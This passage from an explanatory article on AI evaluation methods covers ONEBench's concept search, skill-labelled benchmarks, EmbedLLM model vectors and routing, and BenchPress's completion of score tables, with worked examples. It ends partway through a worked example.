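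Among the seven benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones tended to be less stable. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54%. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96, including some artificial benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt added for reference. The correlation was weaker among the eleven benchmarks that count wins, at 0.61, partly because they had to fill in missing scores. In more than half of these eleven, adding the right models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the top list. Some of these lists held only about five models, so half the length was two places.

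These results are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging change and allowed nearly all of a task's labels to become random, which would not happen on a real leaderboard. When they required at least half of the labels to stay intact, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. Their data for this leaderboard also covered only the top 100 of several thousand models. Those 100 models probably had similar scores, so some of the disagreement between tasks may have been noise.

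How serious the trade-off is for ONEBench depends on why items rank models differently. Ghosh and colleagues assume that models have a true order and that each item measures it with noise. If so, a larger and more varied pool brings the estimated ranking closer to the true one. Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters with different preferences and assume no true order. If models do have different strengths, adding items will not remove the disagreement, and the overall ranking will still depend on the mix of items in the pool.

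## Finding test items by capability keyword

Ghosh and colleagues let users choose the mix of items. Someone who needs a model to help design experiments with antibodies can enter "immunology" and get a ranking of models based only on matching items.

### From a keyword to a ranking

ONEBench distinguishes between tasks and concepts. A task is the kind of work an item requires, such as answering a question or captioning an image, and items carry task tags in advance. A concept is what the item is about, which can be as broad as geometry or as narrow as *Clostridium* bacteria. Nobody could list every concept beforehand, so the software searches for concepts when a user enters a query. For text, the search has four steps:

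1. An embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the query into a list of numbers, as it does with every item in the pool.
2. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the query and the items. It keeps the k closest items, as long as their similarity reaches 0.3.
3. It drops items whose metadata do not meet the user's conditions. MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, records the type of image and the subject area, for example, so a user can ask for diagrams only.
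4. It fits the Plackett–Luce model to the rankings on the remaining items.

Suppose a question about vaccines and antibodies has a similarity of 0.5 to "immunology", and a question about electric circuits has 0.05. Only the first question counts towards the ranking, because its similarity is above the 0.3 threshold for text items. For items with images, the embeddings come from SigLIP, a model that places pictures close to texts describing them, and the threshold is 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the two thresholds separately. Each embedding model has its own typical range of similarities, so 0.7 is not necessarily stricter than 0.3.

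A custom ranking takes almost no extra work because the models' results are already in the pool, but it can only use comparisons the original evaluators made. LegalBench, a set of legal questions, came into the pool through HELM, so models that appear only on the Open LLM Leaderboard have no results on it. If a search for "law" returns mostly LegalBench items, it provides little information about those models.

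The same query can also give a different ranking a year later. If the user asks for the 100 closest items, new items can push old ones off the list. If only the threshold applies, the old items stay and new ones join them. Ghosh and colleagues point out that every item has a unique identifier and the search is deterministic, so it's enough to publish the list of items. That fixes the items, but later results for new models can still change the fitted order of the old models. Reproducing the ranking exactly therefore also requires the list of models and a copy of their results from the date of the original query.

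### Precision and recall

Ghosh and colleagues tested the search on 40 concepts for text. For images, they used the same 40 plus ten visual concepts, such as "judo wrestling". Expert annotators removed incorrectly retrieved items. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for full agreement), was 0.79 for text and 0.91 for images.

Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant. Average precision also takes their order into account. One goes down the list, notes at each relevant item what share of the items so far are relevant, and averages these shares:

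average precision = average of (relevant items among the first i)/i, over all positions i with a relevant item.

If the first, second and fourth items of a list are relevant and the third is not, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.92. Averaged over all concepts, average precision was 0.85 for text and 0.73 for images. Quality varied widely between concepts, and some concepts that worked well in one pool failed in the other.

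| Concept | Average precision, text | Average precision, images |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Neuroscience components | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Photosynthesis | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Vaccines | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Apple iPad | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Pasta | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Food chain | 0.54 | 1.00 |

No text concept scored below 0.54, but 11 of the 50 image concepts scored below 0.5. Without manual filtering, the rankings for those 11 would include many items unrelated to the concept.

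Recall is the share of all relevant items in the pool that the search finds. Ghosh and colleagues do not report it. Measuring it would take much more work, because someone would have to look for relevant items among the tens of thousands the search did not return. A search that finds 20 of 500 immunology questions and nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of 4%. Low recall matters mainly when the missed items differ from the found ones. For example, a question that describes a patient's allergic reaction in everyday words may be far from "immunology" in the embedding, while a textbook definition is close. The ranking would then favour models that do well on definitions.

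Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, tried to reduce this mismatch between keywords and test questions. Their tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. A language model turns the user's request into three invented test questions in different formats, and the tool looks for real items similar to them. An AI judge rated the results for relevance. Compared with searching for the request itself, this method raised the share of the first 20 results that were at least partly relevant from 76% to 89% for topics and from 77% to 84% for skills. It didn't help with concrete applications, such as studying for a college entrance exam, where the share went from 57% to 56%.

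Diddee and colleagues also report a recall of 0.42 for the first 20 items, using topics from MMLU and a set of hard reasoning tasks. This figure is probably the share of retrieved items that came from the intended subject. It can hardly be recall in the usual sense, because 20 items could cover only about 8% of the 246 questions in an average MMLU subject. How much either tool misses is therefore still unknown.

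Ten practitioners rated the items *BenchBrowser* found as relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to a use case. They agreed much less than ONEBench's annotators, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.29, partly because most disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant", a distinction that ONEBench's annotators did not report. It is also easier to agree on whether a question mentions pasta than on whether a right answer shows that a model can help with a certain job. One annotator accepted an integration problem as a test of differential equations, since solving such equations requires integration, and another rejected it.

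A search can only find items that someone has written. When Diddee and colleagues searched for items on writing a function in Python, the AI judge rated 87% of the results as fully relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A ranking for "programming" is therefore mostly about Python, and a Go developer would learn little from it.

### Do models specialise by topic?

Custom rankings are useful only if they differ from the general one for a good reason. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues retrieved 100, 1,000 or 10,000 items for each of the 40 text concepts and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking over the whole pool. As a control, they did the same with random items. The last two columns of the table show the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, calculated from their tau values and ignoring ties.

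| Items | Tau, concept | Tau, random | Pairs reversed, concept | Pairs reversed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 16% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 4.5% | 1% |

With 100 items, most of the disagreement comes from the small sample, since even random items reverse 11% of pairs. The choice of concept adds about 5 percentage points. The last row is weaker evidence about topics, because 10,000 items are more than a tenth of the language pool. There can't be that many questions about perfume or the food chain, so most of the retrieved items must have been only loosely related to the concept.

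Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models specialise across domains, but the random control removes only the effect of sample size. Items on a concept can also differ from the rest of the pool in their source, answer format and difficulty. Based on the sizes they list, about 59% of the language pool consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, while a search for "macroeconomics" probably returns mostly multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A model that does well in exams but writes answers people dislike would rise in the macroeconomics ranking even if it knew no more about economics than about anything else.

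A better control would match each retrieved item with a random item from the same benchmark, in the same format and of similar difficulty. If the ranking on the macroeconomics items still differed more from the general ranking than the ranking on the matched items did, the topic would be the likely cause.

For images, Ghosh and colleagues also compared the overall order of the top models with their order for each concept. The average tau was 0.22 for the top five models and 0.12 for the top ten, so the two orders had little in common. This comparison had no random control, and top models are often so close that chance can reorder them.

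*BenchBrowser* provides evidence that a test's format affects how models rank. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on an existing benchmark and again on items retrieved for the same use. They included only cases where people had rated the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average. To allow for sample size, they also compared rankings on the full benchmark with rankings on small random samples of it. The benchmark and retrieved items produced rankings that agreed about as well as sample size allowed in some cases and were partly reversed in others. On questions about Hinduism, top models on a multiple-choice test came close to last on HellaSwag items, which ask for the best continuation of a text. Knowledge of the topic can't explain this reversal, because both tests cover the same topic. Diddee and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in format, scoring and how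 benchmarks define the same skill.

Other studies kept more of these factors constant. *CoEval* (2026) generated tests in four domains with the same tool and had the same panel of AI judges grade six models. It redrew the items at random 2,000 times to see whether the winners depended on which items were used.

| Domain | Best model | Share of redraws in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | gemini-flash | 100% |
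| Clinical reasoning | gpt-4o-mini | 88% |
| Mathematical word problems | claude-3.5-haiku | 85% |
| Code explanation | gpt-4o-mini | 60% |

Gemini-flash came first in the average over all four domains, although it was the best choice only for legal analysis. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the first three results, but the judges' tastes may have differed between domains. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also used controls, ranking models on random and hourly splits of the data. It found much more one-sided win probabilities when it ranked models separately by language and kind of task.

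Sharma and Nadela (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, found much less specialisation. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very hard questions in eight subject areas. The study used only text-only multiple-choice questions, so the benchmark and format were the same throughout. Across 29 models, the subject scores did not behave like separate abilities, although the rankings varied between subjects slightly more than a single ability predicts. A simulation with the same number of models showed that the method would have detected clearly distinct abilities but might have missed small differences. The test was also least precise for the strongest models, which could hide differences among them.

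Models therefore probably do have different strengths, but ONEBench's test likely overstates how much of this comes from the topic.

### Labelling items by skill

Even an item that is clearly about a topic may test something else. A question about a drug dose may need arithmetic more than pharmacology, and one with a long passage may mainly test reading. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined how much MMLU's questions depend on recall and how much on reasoning, and found that two groups of questions are not interchangeable measures of one ability. It also cites earlier evidence that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves scores on MMLU's successor, MMLU-Pro, but not on MMLU itself. A search for "physics" could therefore return mostly recall questions from MMLU and calculations from MMLU-Pro.

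Several groups have therefore labelled items by the skills they require. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write out solutions to 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and name the skill used in each step, in terms ranging from broad to narrow. Items that share a skill form a slice, and 278 slices had at least 100 items. Three AI models then checked the labels, which were mixed with randomly chosen wrong skills. They accepted 94% of GPT-4o's labels, and a similar share for questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly.

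GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. These gaps are among the largest found across hundreds of subsets of items, so chance has probably enlarged them. With 100 items, the gap between one model and the average of two others can have a standard error of up to about 6 points.

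As a stronger test, Moayeri and colleagues checked whether the skill scores help with new items. They sent each item to the model with the best record on the skills it required, calculated without that item. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2% over using any one of the three models for every item. The models therefore did specialise, but choosing between them by skill helped much less than the gaps on individual skills suggest.

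*EvalTree* (2025) organises the skills a benchmark tests into a hierarchy. A language model describes the capability each item tests, and an embedding model turns the descriptions into numbers. An algorithm then groups similar items and divides the groups into smaller ones, and a language model names each group. The model being evaluated gets a score at every level, so a user can trace a weakness in mathematics to a particular kind of problem.

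Such labels record which skills an item needs, but not how much of each. Zhou and colleagues address this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* by rating each item's demands on 18 scales. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the ratings cover 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks and range from 0 (negligible demand) to above 5. A user could look for items that require a lot of natural science knowledge but little quantitative reasoning, which a search for "biology" cannot do. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these ratings as an item's embedding to choose small subsets of a benchmark that are cheaper to run. Items that make similar demands can then be close together even if their topics are unrelated.

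In 2026, researchers began to combine skill labels with statistical models from educational testing. *Beyond Scores* (2026) has a language model list the abilities that each mathematics question requires and explain why. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,523 items from five benchmarks and the results of 3,811 models. GPT-4o-mini named the skills for each item, and an algorithm merged the resulting 13,276 different phrases into 100 skills. Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 skill-question pairs and accepted 84% by majority vote. Wrong labels directly affect the estimates of ability.

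Arda and colleagues then estimated a separate ability for each model on each skill. When they repeated the fit from different random starting points, the estimates for a skill had an average correlation of 0.96. For IRTNet, a competing method without named skills, the correlation was about zero, and at most 0.43 after they rotated the results to match as closely as possible. IRTNet predicted right and wrong answers on new items slightly better, because it does not restrict each item to its labelled skills, but *SkillEval* better predicted the models' scores on each benchmark.

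They also repeated the routing test on 1,905 new items. Choosing a model for each item by its skills gave 65.7% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for always using the model that was strongest on the training items. This 4-point gain is similar in size to the one Moayeri and colleagues found, even though there were thousands of models to choose from instead of three.

Skill labels do not fully separate an ability from the benchmark that tests it. Of the 100 skills in *SkillEval*, 30 occur in only one of the five benchmarks. Thirteen of these occur only in IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. Routing also gained the most on IFEval, 14 points over a method that gives each model a single ability. When Arda and colleagues left IFEval out of the training data, routing on it got worse because no other benchmark had items for those 13 skills.

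## EmbedLLM: a vector for each model learned from its right and wrong answers

Researchers can also estimate models' strengths without naming any skills. *EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, October 2024) gives each model a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm chooses to best predict which questions the model answers correctly. Most of the models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024.

### Data and method

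Zhuang and colleagues used 112 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They range in size from small ones such as Gemma 2B to Llama 3 70B, and some specialise in coding, medicine or mathematics. The 36,054 questions come from the test sets of ten benchmarks. About 14,000 are from MMLU, and the rest cover school mathematics, medicine, logic, graduate-level science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. Each model answered every question, which gave about 4 million right-or-wrong labels. Because no labels are missing, the method has to be tested on questions left out of training for all models.

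It predicts an answer in four steps:

1. An existing embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns the text of the question into 768 numbers, which stay fixed.
2. A trainable layer projects these onto a shorter list v₁, …, vᵣ. Each of its numbers is a weighted sum of the 768.
3. Each AI model has its own list u₁, …, uᵣ. These numbers are free parameters, and the method knows nothing about the model's size, maker or weights.
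4. The software multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate, and a linear classifier turns the products into a chance p of a right answer:

logit(p) = w₁u₁v₁ + w₂u₂v₂ + … + wᵣuᵣvᵣ + c.

The weights w and the constant c are the same for all models and questions. EmbedLLM is matrix factorisation applied to single items, except that the item vectors come from the text. Plain matrix factorisation instead fits each item's vector to the models' answers, so it needs some models to have answered an item first, whereas EmbedLLM can make a prediction for any new question. *Zipbench* (2026), a method for shrinking benchmarks, uses the plain version, groups items with similar vectors and keeps one from each group.

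Training adjusts the model vectors, the projection and the classifier to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For each label, the loss is

−ln(p) if the answer was right, and −ln(1 − p) if it was wrong.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose r is 2, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and c is −0.5. Model A has the vector (2, 0) and model B has (1, 2). A history question has the vector (1, 0) and an arithmetic question has (0, 2). For model A and the history question,

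logit(p) = 1 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.5,

which is a chance of 82%. The other chances follow in the same way.

| | History question (1, 0) | Arithmetic question (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (2, 0) | 82% | 38% |
| Model B (1, 2) | 62% | 82% |

The loss is 0.20 if A answers the history question correctly and 1.70 if A gets it wrong. After a wrong answer, training changes the numbers to raise the predicted probability of that result. It lowers A's first coordinate by the step size times the prediction error (0.82) times w₁v₁ (here 1). With a step size of 0.1, the coordinate falls from 2 to 1.92. A's second coordinate doesn't change, because the question's second coordinate is 0. After many steps over millions of labels, models that succeed on the same kinds of questions have similar predictions.

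The coordinates of EmbedLLM's actual vectors have no labels such as "history" or "arithmetic". Training only rewards good predictions, so a single coordinate may mix several skills.

### Item response theory as a special case

With the right constants, the formula turns into the Rasch model. Let both weights be 1 and c be 0. Give each model the vector (θ, 1) and each question the vector (1, −d). Then

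logit(p) = θ × 1 + 1 × (−d) = θ − d.

The first coordinate is the model's ability. The second is the same for every model, which allows a term for the question's difficulty. If the question's vector is (a, −ad) instead, the result is a(θ − d), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. EmbedLLM could learn either form, but its training doesn't force it to keep these coordinates constant or to separate ability from difficulty.

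Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *JE-IRT*, used the same data and built this separation into the formula. The direction of a question's vector represents the abilities it needs, and the length represents its difficulty:

logit(p) = (u₁v₁ + … + uᵣvᵣ)/(length of v) − (length of v).

The first term measures how far the model's vector extends in the question's direction. As intended, accuracy fell almost steadily as the question vectors got longer.

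### Accuracy on new questions

Zhuang and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the questions to training, 10% to tuning and 10% to the final test. They compared EmbedLLM with a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts how a model will do on a new question from how it did on the training questions with the most similar text. EmbedLLM predicted 74.1% of the test labels correctly, and the nearest-neighbour method 71.5%. With only 1,000 training questions, the figures were 64.4% and 63.7%.

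Yao and colleagues added simpler baselines, which put these results in perspective.

| Method | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One prediction for all models and questions | 63.4% |
| One prediction per model | 63.6% |
| One prediction per benchmark | 71.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.5% |
| EmbedLLM | 74.1% |

A baseline that predicts the more common label (right or wrong) for each benchmark, regardless of which model is answering, is 71.1% accurate. The vectors add about 3 points to this, so most of EmbedLLM's advantage over a blind guess could come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to. Neither study reports a stricter baseline that makes one prediction for each combination of model and benchmark, which would show how much the text of the individual question contributes.

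The test was also somewhat too easy. In July 2026, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata re-examined the dataset in *When is Routing Meaningful?* and removed about 3,000 duplicate or near-duplicate prompts, some of which differed only in the order of the answer options. With a random split, many of these would have had one copy in the training set and another in the test set. If all the duplicates came in pairs, about 13% of the test questions would have had a duplicate in the training set. This may have raised the accuracy of both EmbedLLM and the nearest-neighbour method. Huot and colleagues did not rerun EmbedLLM on the cleaned data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

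### Choosing a model for each question

The main practical use of the vectors is routing, which means sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. In the example, a router would send history questions to A and arithmetic questions to B. With equal numbers of each, 82% of the answers would be correct, compared with 60% for A alone and 72% for B alone.

Zhuang and colleagues built a router that sent each test question to whichever of the 112 models had the highest predicted chance of answering it correctly. The router did better overall than the best single model. It also did much better than a control that used each model as often as the router did but assigned the questions at random, so the router was matching questions to suitable models. Choosing models for 3,000 questions took 3.8 seconds on one graphics processor.

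Later studies give exact figures. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test without 11 models that had disappeared or failed to run. The best single model answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, and EmbedLLM's router answered 66.5%. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, always using the best model overall gave 55.6%, using the best model for each benchmark gave 62.0%, and routing with *JE-IRT* gave up to 65.2%. Much of the gain there also came from knowing which benchmark a question comes from. Zhuang and colleagues' own router only came close to the best model on each benchmark. The two later studies' results aren't directly comparable, since even the best single model scored differently.

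A router needs only a few models to get this benefit. Huot and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour routing on the cleaned data and got 65% with all 112 models. They also got 65% with nine models chosen for both accuracy and variety, but only 46% with nine chosen for variety alone.

At least one of the 112 models was right on 97% of the questions, but this figure overstates how much more a router could gain. If 112 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, and no router could predict which one.

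The factorisation may also be unnecessary for routing. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) compared several routers on six benchmarks. Linear matrix factorisation averaged 77.3 points, while the simpler nearest-neighbour method averaged 77.2 with 100 neighbours and 74.2 with 10.

Routers that rely on a question's text share a weakness, because similar wording does not guarantee that the same model is best. When Huot and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning, nearest-neighbour routers often switched to a different model. They did not test EmbedLLM's router, which also starts from a text embedding. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) found that routers using text embeddings work well on familiar kinds of tasks but struggle with new ones. They got better results by running each question partway through a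 language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and using the model's internal state instead of the text embedding.

### Predicting a benchmark left out of training

Zhuang and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could predict accuracy on a benchmark they weren't learned from. They removed one benchmark and learned the vectors from the other nine. Using some of the 112 models, they fitted a linear regression to predict a model's accuracy on the missing benchmark from its vector, then applied it to the remaining models. They used a test based on Kendall's tau to check whether the predicted and actual rankings agreed more than chance would explain, at the 5% significance level. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the models.

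| Splits with a significant result, out of 100 | Benchmark left out |
|---|---|
| 100 | LogiQA, MathQA and MedMCQA (each) |
| 98 | PIQA |
| 96 | TruthfulQA |
| 94 | MMLU |
| 93 | GSM8K |
| 10 | GPQA |
| 6 | ASDiv |
| 3 | SocialQA |

Chance alone would produce about 5 significant results in 100, so the vectors contained almost no usable information about the last three benchmarks. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that success on easier questions does not carry over to GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions were extremely hard for these models. Another possible reason is that the models differed too little in accuracy for there to be much to predict. Most did similarly badly on SocialQA, and Yao and colleagues report an average accuracy of only about 4% on ASDiv. ASDiv consists of arithmetic word problems, so such a low figure may mean that the software scored the answers incorrectly.

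The results for the other seven benchmarks are clear, but they are weaker evidence than 100 separate experiments would be, because all the splits reuse the same models. A prediction can also be statistically significant without being accurate. Most importantly, Zhuang and colleagues did not compare the vectors with each model's plain average on the other nine benchmarks. If strong models tend to be strong on every benchmark, that average would also predict the ranking. The test therefore shows that the vectors contain information about general ability, but not that they contain more than a plain average would.

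Fitting the regression still requires some models' scores on the missing benchmark. Yao and colleagues tried a harder task with *JE-IRT*, predicting individual answers on a benchmark left entirely out of training. Prediction accuracy fell slightly for MathQA and LogiQA but much more for PIQA and MMLU, whose questions had less in common with those in the other benchmarks.

### From a vector to a general score

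Ranking models by their vectors requires an added rule that converts each vector into a single score. In the example, A is better at history and B is better at arithmetic, and without such a rule neither (2, 0) nor (1, 2) is higher.

One such rule averages the predicted chances over a chosen set of questions. If half the questions are about history, A scores 60% and B 72%. If 90% are about history, A scores 77% and B 64%. Which model ranks higher depends on the mix of questions, as it does when averaging actual scores. In Zhuang and colleagues' data, an average over all questions would give MMLU almost 40% of the weight.

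The other common rule is a regression on known scores, like the one for missing benchmarks. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a different kind of vector, which describes how strongly each word of a question affects a model's answer. The predicted scores on five benchmarks had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 with the published scores. Each prediction used data from all the other models, often including close relatives of the model being predicted, which may have made prediction easier.

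The number of coordinates in EmbedLLM's vectors doesn't show how many separate abilities the models have. Yao and colleagues describe the vectors as having 252 coordinates, but 112 would be enough to reproduce any pattern of logits for these 112 models, because a table with 112 rows has a matrix rank of at most 112. *JE-IRT* beat EmbedLLM's accuracy with as few as 16 coordinates.

### Why distances between vectors can mislead

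Zhuang and colleagues tested whether similar models have nearby vectors, using six groups of models, three defined by size and three by speciality (coding, biomedicine and physics). In all six groups, members were closer on average to each other than to models outside the group.

The distances are partly arbitrary, however, because different sets of vectors can produce identical predictions. Suppose a third model, C, has the vector (3, 2). It is 2.24 from A and 2 from B, so B is closer. Halving the second coordinate of every model and doubling the second coordinate of every question leaves all the products, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. But A is now at (2, 0), B at (1, 1) and C at (3, 1), so C is closer to A, at a distance of 1.41, than to B, at a distance of 2.

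The same is true of any reversible linear change of the model vectors, including changes that mix coordinates, because the projection of the questions can compensate for it. So the data cannot determine which distances are right. The check on the six groups suggests that training produced sensible distances in this case, but another run could still give different neighbours. Arda and colleagues found that kind of instability in IRTNet.

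It is safer to compare two models by their predicted chances of answering a fixed set of questions correctly, because no change of coordinates affects those chances. Huot and colleagues instead compare the models' actual right and wrong answers. *JE-IRT* also reduces the problem, because stretching its question vectors would change the questions' difficulties. The only linear changes that preserve all its predictions are therefore rotations and reflections, which leave distances unchanged.

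### Adding a new model

EmbedLLM learns all its vectors together, so adding a model means training again, as Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues point out that retraining can shift the vectors of the existing models. A score computed from a model's vector could therefore change even if the model and its answers stayed the same.

Adding a new model doesn't require retraining everything. In *JE-IRT*, Yao and colleagues froze the question vectors and fitted only the new model's vector, which is an ordinary logistic regression. For ten models left out of training, about 290 answers per model gave an accuracy of 71.0% or 72.3%, depending on the text encoder. Training on all models together gave 74.7% and 73.9%. For six newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 240 answers gave 73.5% with one encoder but only 63.2% with the other, so the choice of encoder matters when data are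 scarce.

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, use coordinates with a fixed meaning. They group similar prompts into clusters and describe a new model by its error rate in each one, measured on a small set of prompts with known answers. If it gets 8 of 20 arithmetic prompts wrong, its coordinate for that cluster is 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.11. For each prompt, the router picks the model with the lowest value of

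error rate + λ × cost,

where λ sets how much savings matter. Suppose one model has an error rate of 0.4 and a cost of 1, and another has an error rate of 0.3 and a cost of 5. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.45 and 0.55, so the cheap model gets the prompt. With λ at 0.01, they are 0.41 and 0.35, and the expensive one gets it. The method worked with more than 30 models that the router had not seen in training, and EmbedLLM's dataset was one of the test sets.

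Two other successors can build their vectors without an answer key. Wu and colleagues collect each model's responses to 600 prompts, convert them into text embeddings, and compress these into one vector with a fixed random projection. *ABLE* calculates its vectors from 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and its main version requires access to the model's weights. Both methods compute each vector independently, so adding a model doesn't change the existing vectors. The two teams tested their vectors in EmbedLLM's routing system and reached 67.2% and 67.6%, about a point above EmbedLLM itself.

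These vectors capture how similar models are more than how capable they are. Wu and colleagues used their vectors to identify related models, such as a model and its fine-tuned version, with about 92% accuracy. Prompts made of random words, which have no correct answers, worked just as well. Two models can therefore have similar vectors because they share an origin, even if one is more capable.

The most economical method for estimating ability comes from Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Their formula gives each model a general ability g, which counts on every item, and several further abilities u, which count to different degrees:

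logit(p) = a(g + u₁k₁ + … + uᵣkᵣ − d).

Here d is the item's difficulty, the k's are its weights on the other abilities, and a measures how well the item separates models. Models can be ranked directly by their general ability, but not by their EmbedLLM vectors.

To place a new model, they keep the item values fixed and start from the average abilities of earlier models and the correlations between those abilities. They then choose each question based on the answers so far, favouring those that most reduce uncertainty about the tasks to be predicted. In repeated tests, they fitted the items on 55 models and treated the other 10 as new. The predicted scores on 112 tasks that the new models had not taken were off by less than 7 percentage points on average after 16 answers, and by less than 6 after 128. Taking into account how many tokens (word fragments) each question uses reduced the total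 needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

The 55 earlier models had answered questions from all of these tasks, so the result does not cover a benchmark that no model has taken. The main tests also excluded models that reason at length before answering. An error of 6 or 7 points is small enough to distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but the scores of leading models often differ by less.

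## BenchPress: filling gaps in a table of published scores

EmbedLLM and its successors require each model's results on individual questions, which developers rarely publish. They usually publish one total per benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) introduces BenchPress, a method that works with these totals. It predicts the missing cells in a table of models and benchmarks, so someone can run a new model on a few benchmarks and estimate its other scores. A completed table would also allow plain averages again, because every model would have a measured or predicted score in every column.

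### The table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos first collected scores from the announcements and technical reports of recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These documents usually list competitors' results too, so the two researchers checked the competitors' documents next and repeated this until they found no new models. Then they added scores from public leaderboards. By May 2026 their table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score.

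The researchers merged variants of the same model or benchmark, then dropped every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with scores from fewer than 8 models. Dropping a model or benchmark can push others below these limits, so they repeated this step until nothing changed. The final table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of 11,172 cells filled (23.3%). Models have 31 scores on average, and more than half of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding or tool use. Accuracy was similar with other limits, and often somewhat better with stricter ones because they left a fuller table.

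Some of the remaining columns overlap. The table includes both Humanity's Last Exam and its text-only version, which has 2,158 of the 2,500 questions, and both GPQA Diamond and the larger GPQA set it comes from. Other columns are composites, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which in May 2026 still counted GPQA Diamond. Predicting a composite partly means reconstructing an average from some of the scores that went into it. How much these overlaps improve the reported accuracy is unknown.

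### How a prediction is made

The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage into a logit, after moving scores of 0% and 100% slightly inward. Leave ratings, such as the one from the programming site Codeforces, as they are.
2. Standardise each column, using only its known scores.
3. Fit a formula to the known cells and use it to predict the others.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 to get back to percentages.

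The formula in step 3 adds an offset for the model, an offset for the benchmark and a correction with two factors. If x is a standardised score and g is the mean of all known x's,

predicted x = g + (model's mean − g) + (benchmark's mean − g) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

As in other matrix factorisations, the u's belong to the model and the v's to the benchmark. After step 2 every column has a mean of zero, so g and the benchmark offset vanish. If a is the model's mean standardised score, the formula shortens to

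predicted x = a + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The benchmark's difficulty returns in step 4, which adds the column mean back. The u's and v's are the numbers that minimise

the sum of (x − a − u₁v₁ − u₂v₂)² over all known cells + λ × (the sum of all squared u's and v's).

The second part is a penalty, with λ set to 0.1, that keeps the correction small unless the data clearly support it. Finding all the numbers at once is hard, but if the v's are fixed, an exact formula gives the best u's, and vice versa. Alternating least squares therefore starts with random values and switches between the two calculations until the numbers barely change. BenchPress averages the results of ten random starts.

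#### A worked example

Suppose a model has three known scores, and we want to predict its score in a second mathematics contest. The column means and the v's come from the rest of the table.

| Benchmark | Score | Logit | Column mean | Column standard deviation | x | x − a | (v₁, v₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | (1, 0) |
| Coding | 50% | 0.00 | −0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | (−1, 0) |
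| Science | 80% | 1.39 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0, 1) |

The model's mean a is 0.8. No benchmark here has more than one non-zero coordinate, so each u has its own simple formula:

u₁ = (0.4 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1))/(1² + (−1)² + 0.1) = 0.9/2.1 = 0.43,

u₂ = (0.1 × 1)/(1² + 0.1) = 0.09.

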